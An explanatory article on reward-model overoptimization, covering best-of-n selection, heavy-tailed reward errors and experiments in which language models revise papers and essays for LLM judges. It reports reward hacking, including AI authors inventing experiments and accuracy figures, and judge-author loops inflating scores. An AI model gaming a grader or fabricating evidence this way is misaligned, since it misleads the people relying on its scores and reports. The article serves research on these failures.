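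The next table compares three invented graders, all with A = 0.9, on a question with π = 30%. The pass/fail grader is the one described above. The strict grader scores a tenth of the right answers below every wrong one and the rest above every wrong one. The gullible grader gives its highest scores to a tenth of the wrong answers, followed by all the right answers and then the remaining wrong ones.

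| n | Pass/fail grader | Strict grader | Gullible grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| 4 | 65% | 72% | 59% |
| 8 | 77% | 92% | 53% |
| 16 | 79% | 99% | 31% |
| Very large | 79% | 100% | 0% |

The three graders have the same accuracy at n = 2 and fairly similar accuracy at n = 4, but as n grows, their accuracies approach 79%, 100% and 0%. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that if a grader's accuracy approaches a value below 100%, other graders can match its results arbitrarily closely over any range of small n, yet have accuracy that goes to 100% or to zero as n grows.

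They found a milder version of this in practice. On one school mathematics question, several language-model judges gave almost the same accuracy with up to three candidates, then diverged. Across all the questions, a judge with 4 billion parameters and one with 32 billion did equally well with few candidates, but a gap opened between them as the number of candidates grew.

Overoptimization cannot occur if higher-scoring answers are always at least as likely to be right as lower-scoring ones. In that case, accuracy may stop rising as n grows, but it never falls. This condition fails at the top of the score range for the gullible grader and for some real reward models. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, accuracy fell between its peak and n = 512 from 79.3% to 71.5% on school mathematics problems, from 11.5% to 8.5% on competition problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on a mixed set of hard reasoning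 tasks.

In one of the mathematics problems, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. Among a thousand answers, the one that the reward model scored highest explained each step at length but calculated Raymond's load as half of David's instead of half of Sarah's, so its final answer was wrong. Answers with long, orderly explanations are often correct, but a large set of candidates will also include some that are wrong.

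Developers can get a better forecast by measuring the ROC curve itself. Dorner and colleagues collected 1,000 answers to a question, scored them all, and checked which were right. They used the resulting curve to predict the accuracy of best-of-n closely, and in one case their predictions were always within a percentage point. This method requires knowing the correct answer, and the start of the curve is the hardest part to measure because the top 1% of 1,000 answers is only ten answers.

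The impossibility result is compatible with the success of Gao and colleagues in predicting results for 60,000 candidates from results for 1,000. Dorner and colleagues make only mild technical assumptions about the grader, while the 2022 prediction relied on a particular formula and concerned average gold scores rather than right and wrong answers. The formula's success shows that reward models trained in similar ways had similar errors, at least in that setup. A developer with a different reward model has no guarantee that its errors follow the same curve.

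### Why quality usually rises at first

In the online course, resubmitting an unchanged project could raise its grade without improving its quality. Best-of-n selection usually improves quality at first, because the candidates differ and even a mediocre reward model scores some good answers higher than bad ones.

Best-of-n is most like resubmission in the course when the reward model's scores are almost unrelated to quality. This was nearly true of the proxies that Gao and colleagues trained on fewer than 2,000 comparisons. With such a model, the winning score keeps rising as n grows, but the quality of the winners hardly changes, just as if the system had kept regrading the same answer.

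Best-of-n selection can also do worse than resubmission in the course. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an exact calculation, for up to 4,096 candidates, in which quality falls as soon as selection begins. The reward model makes its largest error on an answer that the language model already gives often. Suppose 60% of all answers contain the same mistake and the reward model scores these above everything else. The user gets the mistake 60% of the time with one candidate and 84% of the time with two, because the user now avoids it only if both candidates do.

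## When more candidates stop helping

The pass/fail, strict and gullible graders ordered pairs of answers equally well, but their results diverged as n grew, because only the highest scores matter with many candidates. With 64 candidates, the winner has a 47% chance of coming from the top 1% of scores for answers to that question. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a flaw at the top of the range stays hidden until n is large enough for candidates to score that high. If a reward model is wrong only in the top 0.1% of its scores, the winner comes from that part 1.6% of the time with 16 candidates, 6% with 64 and 64% with 1,024. The outcome at large n therefore depends on how common very large errors are and which answers they favour.

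### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is its far end, where the rare extreme values lie. Human height has a light tail, since nobody is three times as tall as the average adult. Wealth has a heavy tail, since a few people own many thousands of times the average. If two strangers have a combined height of four metres, both are probably about two metres tall, but if they have a combined fortune of a billion dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it.

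Formally, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve:

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0

The table compares three distributions that a reward model's errors might follow.

| Distribution of the error | Chance of exceeding 4 | Chance of exceeding 8 | How much rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 1.6 quadrillion | 51 billion times |
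| Laplace, scale 1 | 1 in 109 | 1 in 6,000 | 55 times |
| Power law, P(X > x) = 1/x³ | 1 in 64 | 1 in 512 | 8 times |

The Laplace distribution, which looks like two exponential curves back to back, is on the boundary between light-tailed and heavy-tailed distributions. It counts as light-tailed, but extreme values are far more common in it than in a normal distribution.

### Independent errors and very high scores

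Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied how the likely quality of answers scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. They too split the score into quality and error, and they assumed the two are independent. Increasing n in best-of-n is similar to raising the threshold, because a larger n tends to raise the winning score.

If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, as a normal curve's is, and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of answers scoring above a threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, their expected quality instead returns to the average of all answers, while the score keeps rising. Kwa and colleagues call this return "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make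 it a target.

A threshold of 10 shows why the tails matter. An answer with a quality of 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, while one with a quality of 2 needs at least 8. Under the normal curve in the table, an error above 8 is about 80 million times likelier than one above 10, so nearly all the answers that pass are good ones. Under the power law, an error above 8 is only twice as likely. At a threshold of 100, the better answer is just 6% more likely to pass under the power law, and this advantage keeps shrinking as the threshold rises. The answers that pass are then almost a random sample of ordinary answers that got enormous errors, so best-of-n at very large n resembles resubmitting an unchanged project.

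The proof also has to show that other ways of reaching a high score are rare. An answer of extremely high quality could pass with little error, but quality has a lighter tail than error, so this is much rarer than an extreme error. Moderately high quality and a moderately large error could add up to the threshold, but with a heavy tail, a large sum nearly always comes from one very large part. Very poor answers are rare and need an even larger error to pass.

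Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in training. Developers who train a language model to earn high scores usually penalize it for moving its answers too far from the original model's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the original scores are heavy-tailed, the average score can rise by any amount with almost no divergence. To add roughly 10 points to the average, the model could give answers that score above 1,000 about 1% of the time, or above a million about 0.001% of the time. The divergence approaches zero as these answers become rarer and their scores higher. A small divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that a high score reflects high quality.

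The result for light tails requires errors to be independent of quality; averaging zero at every level of quality is not enough. In a counterexample from the paper, quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Answers with quality between −1 and 1 get normal errors with standard deviation 2, and all others get exact scores. A score of 10 then almost always belongs to a middling answer with a large error, because answers with a true quality of 10 are far rarer. Kwa and colleagues say the quality of the top scorers approaches 0. It should approach 1, because the best middling answers need the smallest errors to reach a high score. With either limit, quality stops rising even though no error is heavy-tailed.

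They also looked at the scores of two public reward models, a small one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. The small model's scores for 30,000 random sequences of word fragments looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. Starling's scores for random sequences were harder to classify. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, although samples of this size reveal little about rarer values.

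Kwa and colleagues therefore think the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured most likely came from reward model errors that depended on quality. For example, answers with very high scores may have had features that raised their scores but that people would not like.

### Quality with an upper limit

Gui and colleagues studied the case in which quality has a maximum, since an answer cannot be better than correct. Suppose that 30% of answers are right, that a right answer should score 1 and a wrong one 0, and that the reward model adds an error to each score. The table shows how often the highest-scoring answer is right when n is extremely large.

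| Error | Winner is right |
|---|---|
| Normal, same spread for all answers | 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1, same spread for all answers | 54% |
| Heavy-tailed, same spread for all answers | 30% |
| Normal, wider spread for wrong answers | 0% |

A right answer scores one point higher on average than a wrong one. With normal errors, this advantage matters more as the winning score rises, so accuracy keeps improving, though ever more slowly. With Laplace errors, each extra point of error is rarer by the same factor, e (about 2.7), so the advantage multiplies the odds of a right answer by e at any winning score above 1. The odds therefore rise from 30:70 to about 82:70, a 54% chance of a right answer, and then stay there.

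With heavy-tailed errors, accuracy usually improves at first, but the head start eventually stops helping and accuracy returns to that of a single answer. Gui and colleagues calculated the best n for errors from Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, when half of the answers are right. Accuracy peaks at 11 candidates with three degrees of freedom, and at 22 to 24 with five, which makes the tails lighter.

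Even very rare heavy-tailed errors eventually have this effect. If a reward model's errors are normally distributed on all but one answer in a million, and vary wildly on that one, accuracy will still fall back in the end. Halving the frequency of the wild errors roughly doubles the number of candidates a developer can use before noticing them. It is therefore unsafe here too to extrapolate beyond the number of candidates tested.

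In the last row of the table, all the errors have light tails, but the reward model's errors vary more for wrong answers. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, a score of 2 is about twice as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one, while a score of 5 is nearly eight times as likely for a wrong one. As n grows, the winning scores rise into the range where wrong answers dominate, and best-of-n becomes worse than picking an answer at random. More generally, when errors are normal and their spread varies with quality, the winner's quality approaches the level at which the spread is widest.

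Gui and colleagues checked these predictions in simulations with up to 512 candidates. Quality never measurably fell with normal or Laplace errors. With the heaviest-tailed errors, a better reward model delayed and reduced the fall but did not prevent it. When scores and quality had a correlation of 0.5, quality peaked at 12 candidates and then fell by 0.50 standard deviations. When the correlation was 0.95, it peaked at 32 candidates and then fell by 0.30 standard deviations.

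Quality fell in four of six settings when the simulated errors were widest for poor work. In one of those four, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

### Tests on real answers

The theory doesn't establish which kind of error real reward models make. Gui and colleagues first had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, write 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 school problems from GSM8K. Four reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters scored the answers. With normal input, none of the eight combinations of test and reward model showed a statistically clear fall in accuracy up to n = 256.

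In one case, accuracy clearly fell when the reward models received only the answers, without the questions. With Tulu-3 8B, the largest of these models, accuracy on the competition problems peaked at four candidates and then dropped by 6 percentage points. The missing question can't fully explain this, because the clear drop disappeared when the researchers replaced the question with the words "Question omitted" and kept the usual chat format. The unfamiliar format may have been part of the cause.

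Gui and colleagues then used a public collection with 32 answers to each question from four language models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Its five tasks cover mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. With 13 reward models, this made 65 combinations of task and reward model. For each combination, they checked for a warning sign: whether the four top-scoring answers to a question were right less often than the average answer. This happened in six of the 65 combinations, all on MBPP+, a test of short Python programs.

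| Reward model on MBPP+ | Pairs in the right order | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus-7B showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. Four of the other reward models made results worse from the second candidate on, as expected, because they ranked more than half of the pairs in the wrong order.

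All six were close to guessing or worse, so none is an example of a reward model that is accurate on average and fails only at the top. The simulations show that this kind of failure can happen, but the real answers provide no clear case of it. In this collection, the share of pairs in the right order predicted which combinations needed a smaller n about as well as the check on the top four answers did.

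The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs. They more often had valid syntax and a description of the function, but less often included examples or tests. The failures also depended on which language model wrote the code. When the reward model Eurus-7B scored the programs, Llama 3's top-scoring programs were correct 13 percentage points more often than its average program, while Claude 3 Haiku's were correct less often than its average, by a similar margin. A value of n that is safe for one combination of language model and reward model may therefore be unsafe for another.

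### Right and wrong answers in competition

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a comparison between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. At small n, the outcome depends mostly on which group usually scores higher. At large n, it depends on which group has more extreme high scores. Together these effects give four phases, which are determined by the two groups' averages and spreads if the scores are normally distributed.

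| Higher average score | Wider spread | Accuracy as n grows | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | Rises | 18% |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls | 71% |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | Falls, then rises | 1% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls | 10% |

The shares come from an unusually large set of answers, with 10,000 for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. The problems cover school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. Yano and colleagues scored all the answers with six reward models and simulated best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates.

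For the phase in which accuracy rises and then falls, they derive a rough estimate of the turning point:

n* ≈ exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

Here μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. The turning point is at about 7 candidates if the standard deviation of wrong answers is 1.5, about 3,000 if it is 1.25, and 5 × 10²¹ if it is 1.1, which is far beyond practical use. Whether a developer ever sees the fall therefore depends on small differences in spread.

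If scores followed normal curves, accuracy would eventually fall to zero in about 80% of the cases in the table. Yet average accuracy over all problems kept rising. With Qwen3-8B, one of the Skywork reward models, it rose from 33.5% at 32 candidates to 39.5% at 8,192. For some problems, accuracy may start to fall only beyond 8,192 candidates.

Many of the scores also don't fit a normal curve well. For the same Skywork model on competition problems, scores passed a test of normality for 41% of the sets of right answers but only 9% of the sets of wrong ones. The wide spread in wrong answers' scores often came from very low scores. When Llama 3 wrote the answers, wrong answers' scores had a longer tail on the low side in 10 of 12 combinations of benchmark and reward model. Best-of-n never selects answers with very low scores, so this part of the spread can't harm it.

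On the problems that Yano and colleagues class as reward hacking, accuracy with the Skywork model fell from 16% at 32 candidates to 5% at 8,192. These figures confirm that severe failures occur on individual problems, but they give little indication of how common failure is, because the problems were chosen for failing. The results at the largest n are also fragile because the simulations drew candidates from a fixed set of 10,000 answers. With 8,192 candidates, the result for a problem depends largely on whether a few top-scoring answers are right.

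The two 2026 papers agree on the mechanism. Gui and colleagues also find that normally distributed errors lead to failure when wrong answers have the wider spread. Both papers conclude that a heavy tail in the overall scores does not by itself indicate failure, because the extreme scores may belong to right answers.

Gui and colleagues call the danger rare, while Yano and colleagues take the wider spread of wrong answers as possible evidence that reward hacking is frequent. They differ partly because they measured different things. Gui and colleagues averaged accuracy over all the problems in a task, with at most 256 candidates, so gains on some problems could hide losses on others. The 71% counts individual problems that had the conditions for a fall in accuracy, whether or not accuracy fell. For a developer who uses one n for a whole task, the average is more relevant, and in both sets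 of experiments it usually rose or levelled off.

### The dispute over best-of-n

Theorists also disagree about whether best-of-n is a good use of a reward model, even with the best choice of n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that in general it is not. Sriraman and Block (the same Block) reach a more favourable conclusion under different assumptions. Both papers compare best-of-n with a hypothetical better language model, and their results require the actual model to produce the better model's good answers often enough for sampling to find them.

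| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true quality | Win rate against a reference answer |
| Error of the reward model | Average squared gap between score and quality | Average disagreement over which of two answers is better |
| How much rarer the good answers may be in the actual model | Average ratio of the two models' probabilities | Share of the better model's probability above a chosen multiple of the actual model's |
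| Best-of-n at the best n | Not optimal in general | Optimal apart from a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-n at very large n | Can get worse | Can get worse |

Let quality run from 0 to 1, let ε² be the average squared error, and let C be the average ratio in the third row. Huang and colleagues prove that, once n is large enough relative to C, the shortfall in quality compared with the better model is at most a constant times

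C log(1/ε) / n + √(nε²)

The first part shrinks as n grows, because the candidates are more likely to include a good answer. The second part grows, because the candidates are also more likely to include an answer that the reward model overrates by a rare, large error. An average squared error of 0.0001 could mean that the reward model overrates 1% of answers by 0.1, or one answer in 10,000 by a full point. A hundred candidates will probably include a slightly overrated answer, and 10,000 will probably include a badly overrated one. The possible loss therefore grows from about 0.1 to about 1.

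At the best n, the two parts balance and the upper bound on the shortfall is roughly proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n can't do better than this in the worst case, but a more cautious selection rule achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. Cutting ε to an eighth of its value would reduce the shortfall to a quarter with best-of-n and to an eighth with the other rule.

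Best-of-n does almost as well as the cautious rule if no answer is much more likely under the better model than under the actual one. This holds for questions with right and wrong answers, where the better model can be one that gives only the actual model's right answers. If the actual model is right 30% of the time, each right answer is about 3.3 times as likely under the better model.

Their experiments used such questions and so could not test the main argument for the cautious rule. With the small language model Phi-3-Mini and n = 8,192, the weakest of four reward models lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6% compared with a single answer, while the other three raised it by 4% to 13%. On competition mathematics, all four raised accuracy, by as much as 42%. The cautious rule avoided the loss with the weakest reward model, but in many other cases the difference between the rules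 was within the margin of error.

Sriraman and Block object to squared error because multiplying all scores by ten changes the error but not which answers best-of-n selects. Their measure of error depends only on how the scores rank the answers. They prove that the shortfall in win rate has one part that grows with n times this error and another that shrinks as n grows. They also prove that no other selection rule can have a much better guarantee.

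The two conclusions are compatible because finding rare, exceptional answers can raise average quality a lot while barely changing the win rate. Suppose most answers deserve between 4 and 6 points and one in a thousand deserves 100. A system that always returns an answer worth 6 wins nearly 100% of comparisons with a typical answer, but it falls 94 points short of the best answer. The cases in which Huang and colleagues prove best-of-n suboptimal depend on rare answers of this kind. Their result is more relevant to someone searching for one outstanding solution, while Sriraman and Block's is more relevant to a company that wants users to prefer its chatbot's replies.

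The guarantee for win rate is still weak for realistic reward models. A win rate can't fall short by more than 1, so the guarantee is useless once the part that grows with n reaches 1. With an error of 0.01, that happens by 100 candidates. The error measure also counts half an error whenever two equally good answers get different scores. On questions that the language model answers correctly 30% of the time, even a reward model that gives every answer a different score and never puts a wrong answer above a right one has an error of 0.29. Best-of-n with that reward model would keep improving as n grew, but the guarantee would already be useless at four candidates.

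## Resubmitting to a language model that grades

Resubmitting a text to a language-model judge resembles resubmission in the online course more than best-of-n selection does, because the judge can give the same text different scores. Most experiments on this use scientific papers. Some conferences already send authors AI reviews alongside the human ones, and an author can ask a language model for a score, change a few sentences and ask again.

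### Regrading an unedited paper

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) used 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for conferences on language technology. Conferences had accepted about two-thirds of them. Reviewers in this system give an overall score from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The researchers had language models review the papers under five sets of instructions, and four of the models did so three times under each set.

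On average, 40.5% of papers did not get the same score in all three runs, and 22.1% got scores more than half a point apart. The share of papers with differing scores depended heavily on the model and the instructions, ranging from 8.8% in one setup with Llama-3.3-70B to 84.7% in one with Qwen3.6-35B. This instability barely shows in a model's average error or its correlation with human scores, which changed by only about 0.02 from one run to the next because the increases and decreases in scores nearly cancelled out.

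Hatzel and colleagues also had Qwen3.6-35B regrade every unedited paper ten times. The last score was higher than the first for 27% of papers, lower for 28% and the same for 45%. The scores did not drift, because nothing in this procedure favoured high scores over low ones.

Keeping the highest of the ten scores would have raised scores, and the share of ties gives a rough estimate of how much. On a half-point scale, two gradings agree 45% of the time if the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.28 points. That much noise implies three identical scores for 23% of papers, close to the 21% found in the three-run test with this model and these instructions. The highest of ten scores would then average about 0.43 points more than a single score. About 69% of papers would finish above their first score, and the rest would match it.

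That gain is 11% of the scale. The students in the course who made no commits gained 28% of their scale, probably because peers are noisier and because these students had started from unusually low grades. But a small gain can matter near a cut-off. Suppose the judge's scores for a paper centre on 3.0 and the author wants 3.5. Each attempt has about a 19% chance of succeeding, so an author who tries ten times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

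A coarser scale makes score changes rarer but larger. Under one set of instructions that allowed only whole numbers, Qwen's three scores differed for 61% of papers, compared with 79% under the half-point instructions used for the ten regradings. Every difference on the whole-number scale was at least one point.

### Changing only the wording

In the main experiment, the papers changed between gradings. Qwen3.6-35B first reviewed a paper. Then, acting as the author, it read the review and proposed one edit from a list of permitted types, such as clarifying a sentence or reordering a passage. In a third role, it blocked any edit whose type was not on the list. After ten rounds, the researchers compared the last score with the first.

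| Edits over ten rounds | Score rose | Unchanged | Score fell | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 45% | 28% | −0.03 |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% | 0.20 |
| Looser instructions, same list of edits | 31% | 44% | 25% | 0.07 |
| Invented evidence allowed | 36% | 36% | 28% | 0.10 |

The effect size d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. A d of 0.20 is conventionally small, and here it corresponds to an average rise of roughly a tenth of a point. Scores rose for 36% of papers after cosmetic edits, which is less impressive given that they rose for 27% with no edits. An author who asked for ten scores on an unedited paper and kept the best would gain about four times as much as from ten rounds of cosmetic editing.

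The edits helped more with papers that a conference had rejected. Of these, 42% got a higher score after editing and 19% got a lower one. Regression to the mean does not explain this. Human reviewers, not Qwen, had rejected the papers, so there was no reason to expect Qwen's first scores to be unluckily low, and the scores of unedited rejected papers did not rise on regrading.

Allowing the model in the author's role to invent evidence helped less than Hatzel and colleagues expected. The model almost always described extra experiments that nobody had run, and rarely made up better results. The researchers suggest that its safety training held it back, or that the additions contradicted the rest of the paper and the reviewer penalised the inconsistency.

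Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVAL*, found another small effect of wording. They had a language model rewrite human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content, including the reported results. At a polishing rate of 40%, the average AI review score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 on a scale from 1 to 10.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, report a larger gain from a single rewrite. They took 60 submissions to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and gave a language model each paper's full text, AI review and score. The model then rewrote the whole paper, which cost about 25 cents. The average gain was 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, across all 24 combinations of four versions of the instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. The papers were chosen at random rather than for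 their low scores, so regression to the mean should not have raised the average.

The looser instructions in the table were adapted from these, yet they produced almost no gain. Hatzel and colleagues set a strict threshold for statistical significance because they ran twelve tests, and the effect did not meet it (p = 0.012). The difference in scales explains little of the disagreement, because a gain of 0.45 is 5% of the range from 1 to 10, while the looser instructions moved scores by less than 1% of the range from 1 to 5.

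A more likely reason is that the original instructions went well beyond rewording, telling the model to resolve every weakness and to add missing comparisons and analysis. Baumann and colleagues read five papers that had gained at least a point and found mostly stylistic changes, but also a section of invented accuracy figures and a new theorem without a proof. Hatzel and colleagues removed the instructions that could lead to such additions and allowed one small edit per round. The reviewing models also differed. In the ICLR experiment, a GPT model did all the rewriting, and GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did.

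Neither experiment had people grade the papers before and after, so it is unclear how much of either gain was inflation. Clearer writing improves a paper, and a human reviewer might have rewarded it too, but an invented table makes a paper worse. Scores also rose when Claude graded the papers, so the gain was not limited to graders from the company whose model wrote the rewrites, but Claude may have the same weaknesses as the GPT models.

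### What AI reviewers have in common

Baumann and colleagues measured how closely reviewers' scores for the same papers agree.

| Pair of reviewers | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two humans, all ICLR 2026 papers | 0.18 |
| Two humans, 60-paper sample | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.1 and a human | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a human | 0.12 |
| Either AI reviewer and a human, pooled | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 |

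An AI reviewer agrees with a human about as well as a second human does, which is poorly. The two AI reviewers agree with each other much better. This could mean that they are simply less noisy judges of quality, and a short calculation tests that explanation. If the only thing that all these reviewers had in common was the quality that humans respond to, the correlations would satisfy

r(GPT, Claude) = r(GPT, human) × r(Claude, human) / r(human, human)

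With the figures from the sample, the right-hand side is 0.26 × 0.12 / 0.14, or about 0.22. The actual correlation is 0.49, so more than half of the agreement between GPT and Claude comes from something they share with each other but not with human reviewers. Much of it is probably shared error, which averaging their scores would not remove.

The correlation of 0.49 calls for caution because it comes from only 60 papers. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.66, and the lower end is close to 0.22. The models may also agree about real faults that human reviewers overlook, in which case their agreement would reflect quality rather than error. Baumann and colleagues point out that human scores predict whether a paper is accepted better than scores from reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written. Among 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, a random accepted paper had a higher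 average human score than a random rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the flagged reviews. But conferences base their decisions partly on those same human reviews, so the comparison favours humans.

The wording of the reviews suggests that some of the shared error comes from AI reviewers repeating the same questions. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22% of the papers, and GPT-5.1's most common phrase appeared in its reviews of 13%. In a sample of human-written and AI-assisted reviews from the conference, no phrase of similar length appeared in even 1%. An author who knows an AI reviewer's usual questions can answer them in advance, whether or not they matter for the paper.

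Other studies report closer agreement between AI and human reviewers, partly because they measure it differently. Hatzel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between Qwen and human reviewers, slightly above the 0.26 between two humans in their data. But they compared each AI score with the nearest human score, which makes the agreement look better. Compared with the average human score, their best arrangement was off by 0.65 points, while guessing 2.5 for every paper would have been off by 0.68.

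Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.53 for GPT-5.5, but they tested it on 50 rejected papers with human scores between 1 and 4 and 50 accepted papers with scores between 6 and 9. Reviewers can agree more easily when the papers in the middle are left out. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, report 0.57 for their own AI reviewer, but they compare it with the average of a paper's human ratings, which is less noisy than a single rating. If the correlation between humans is 0.18, a correlation of 0.26 with one reviewer would become about 0.42 with the average of four.

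These figures affect how far one AI reviewer can be used to check another. If an author revises a paper to raise its score from GPT and its score from Claude rises too, the revision probably did more than exploit a quirk of GPT, though it may have exploited an error that both models make.

### Essays and a judge that remembers

Wording and substance usually change together when a writer takes a judge's advice. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on this kind of revision, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models have long overtaken both, so the effect sizes may not apply today, but the design is still useful because people graded every version.

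The researchers began with 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. One copy of a model judged each essay, giving advice and a score from 1 to 10, and another copy rewrote it. They repeated this for five rounds. Three people with a background in the humanities graded each version by the same rubric, and none of them saw two versions of the same essay. A separate copy of the model, the offline judge, also graded each version without seeing the conversation that produced it.

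With GPT-3.5, the judge in the conversation gave the rewritten essays much higher scores than people did, and its scores stayed high in the last round while the human scores fell. The offline judge was the same model, but its scores stayed close to the human ones. Most of the inflation therefore came from the conversation rather than from a fixed bias toward the rewritten texts, which the offline judge would have shared. A judge whose context includes its earlier advice and the earlier drafts may give higher scores for following the advice rather than for the quality of the result.

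Scores became inflated when the two copies, judge and author, saw the same number of earlier rounds of the conversation, and more so with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap between the judge and the human graders was no longer statistically significant, though with only 23 essays it could still have been substantial. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way.

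GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the human scores for its essays rose in the later rounds. This comparison covers only two models, so it is weak evidence that stronger judges are safer.

One of the published examples, from GPT-3.5, also contains an accidental regrading. In one round the author returned the essay apparently unchanged, and the judge lowered its score for detail from 9 to 7 and asked for more specifics. In the first round, light rephrasing had raised the detail score from 5 to 8. Individual scores in such a loop thus contain considerable noise that is new each round, as well as the inflation that builds up over the conversation.

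### Research papers and a second AI reviewer

Vats and colleagues avoided the problem of memory by giving their AI reviewer only the current version of a paper. They had an AI agent revise 25 rejected and 5 borderline ICLR papers over five rounds. The agent could change the code, run new experiments and rewrite the text, but it had to keep the central idea. After each round, the agent received a fresh review, including the score.

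The average score rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for each paper's best revision. Choosing the best revision introduces the same selection effect as keeping a student's highest grade. The detailed scores for ten randomly chosen papers show how much this effect changes the average.

| Version | Average score of the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Original | 5.3 |
| First revision | 5.0 |
| Second revision | 5.1 |
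| Third revision | 5.8 |
| Fourth revision | 5.7 |
| Fifth revision | 5.8 |
| Each paper's best revision | 6.6 |

The gain is 0.5 points from the original to the last revision, and 1.3 points from the original to the best revision. One of the papers started with a score of 5, and its revisions scored 3, 6, 4, 5 and 5. It gained a point if measured by its best revision, but nothing if measured by its last.

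Scores for revisions of the same paper had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. If all of that variation were independent grading noise, the highest of five scores would average about 1.3 points above a typical score, even though the revisions were equally good. Some of the variation must come from real differences between versions, but separating those differences from noise would require repeated reviews of the same version.

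Selection explains only part of the rise in scores. In a control condition, the agent never saw a review and revised its papers under a fixed instruction to criticise its own work. The same AI reviewer scored these versions, so they had as many chances of a lucky score, but their scores rose much less. Seeing the reviews therefore helped the agent improve the papers, tailor them to the reviewer, or both.

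To tell these apart, Vats and colleagues used a second AI reviewer, Stanford Reviewer, whose reviews the agent never saw. Its scores also rose, from 5.50 for the originals to 6.15 at the best revision, a little over half the gain in the first reviewer's scores. The researchers conclude that the papers had genuinely improved. The second reviewer's scores are good evidence that the gains were not specific to the first reviewer, but weaker evidence of quality, because two AI reviewers can share errors and no human reviewer graded the revisions.

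The kinds of criticism the agent resolved are better evidence of real improvement. By the researchers' count, it resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself, such as a lack of novelty. The agent was told not to replace the idea, so it could do little about the second group. If it had merely learned to write in a way the reviewer liked, the complaints about novelty might have faded too, but most persisted. The researchers also checked the 23 earlier works the reviewer cited to support those complaints and found that all of them existed and were relevant.

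A count of resolved criticisms is only convincing if somebody checks the revisions, because a reviewer without memory may raise different points each time. Li and colleagues compared AI reviews of 22 papers before and after an AI revision to measure how often a complaint disappears without being addressed. They looked at the complaints that appeared only in the first review and set aside 56 that would have needed new experiments or figures. Two people read both versions of each paper and found that the revision had addressed 81 of the remaining 174 complaints (47%). The other 93 had disappeared although the problem was still there.

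### Revising after a low score

The simulation by Li and colleagues also resembles how students resubmitted after a disappointing grade. They collected 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR and had an AI agent write 100 more on matching topics. AI reviewers scored all 200, and papers that averaged below 6 went through rounds of revision and new reviews.

In the first round of revision, scores rose by 0.26 to 0.43 points, depending on the reviewing model and on whether a person or an AI had written the paper. For the human-written papers, the researchers included only those that all three reviewing models had scored below 6, so part of the rise is probably regression to the mean. A control group of unedited papers would have shown how much.

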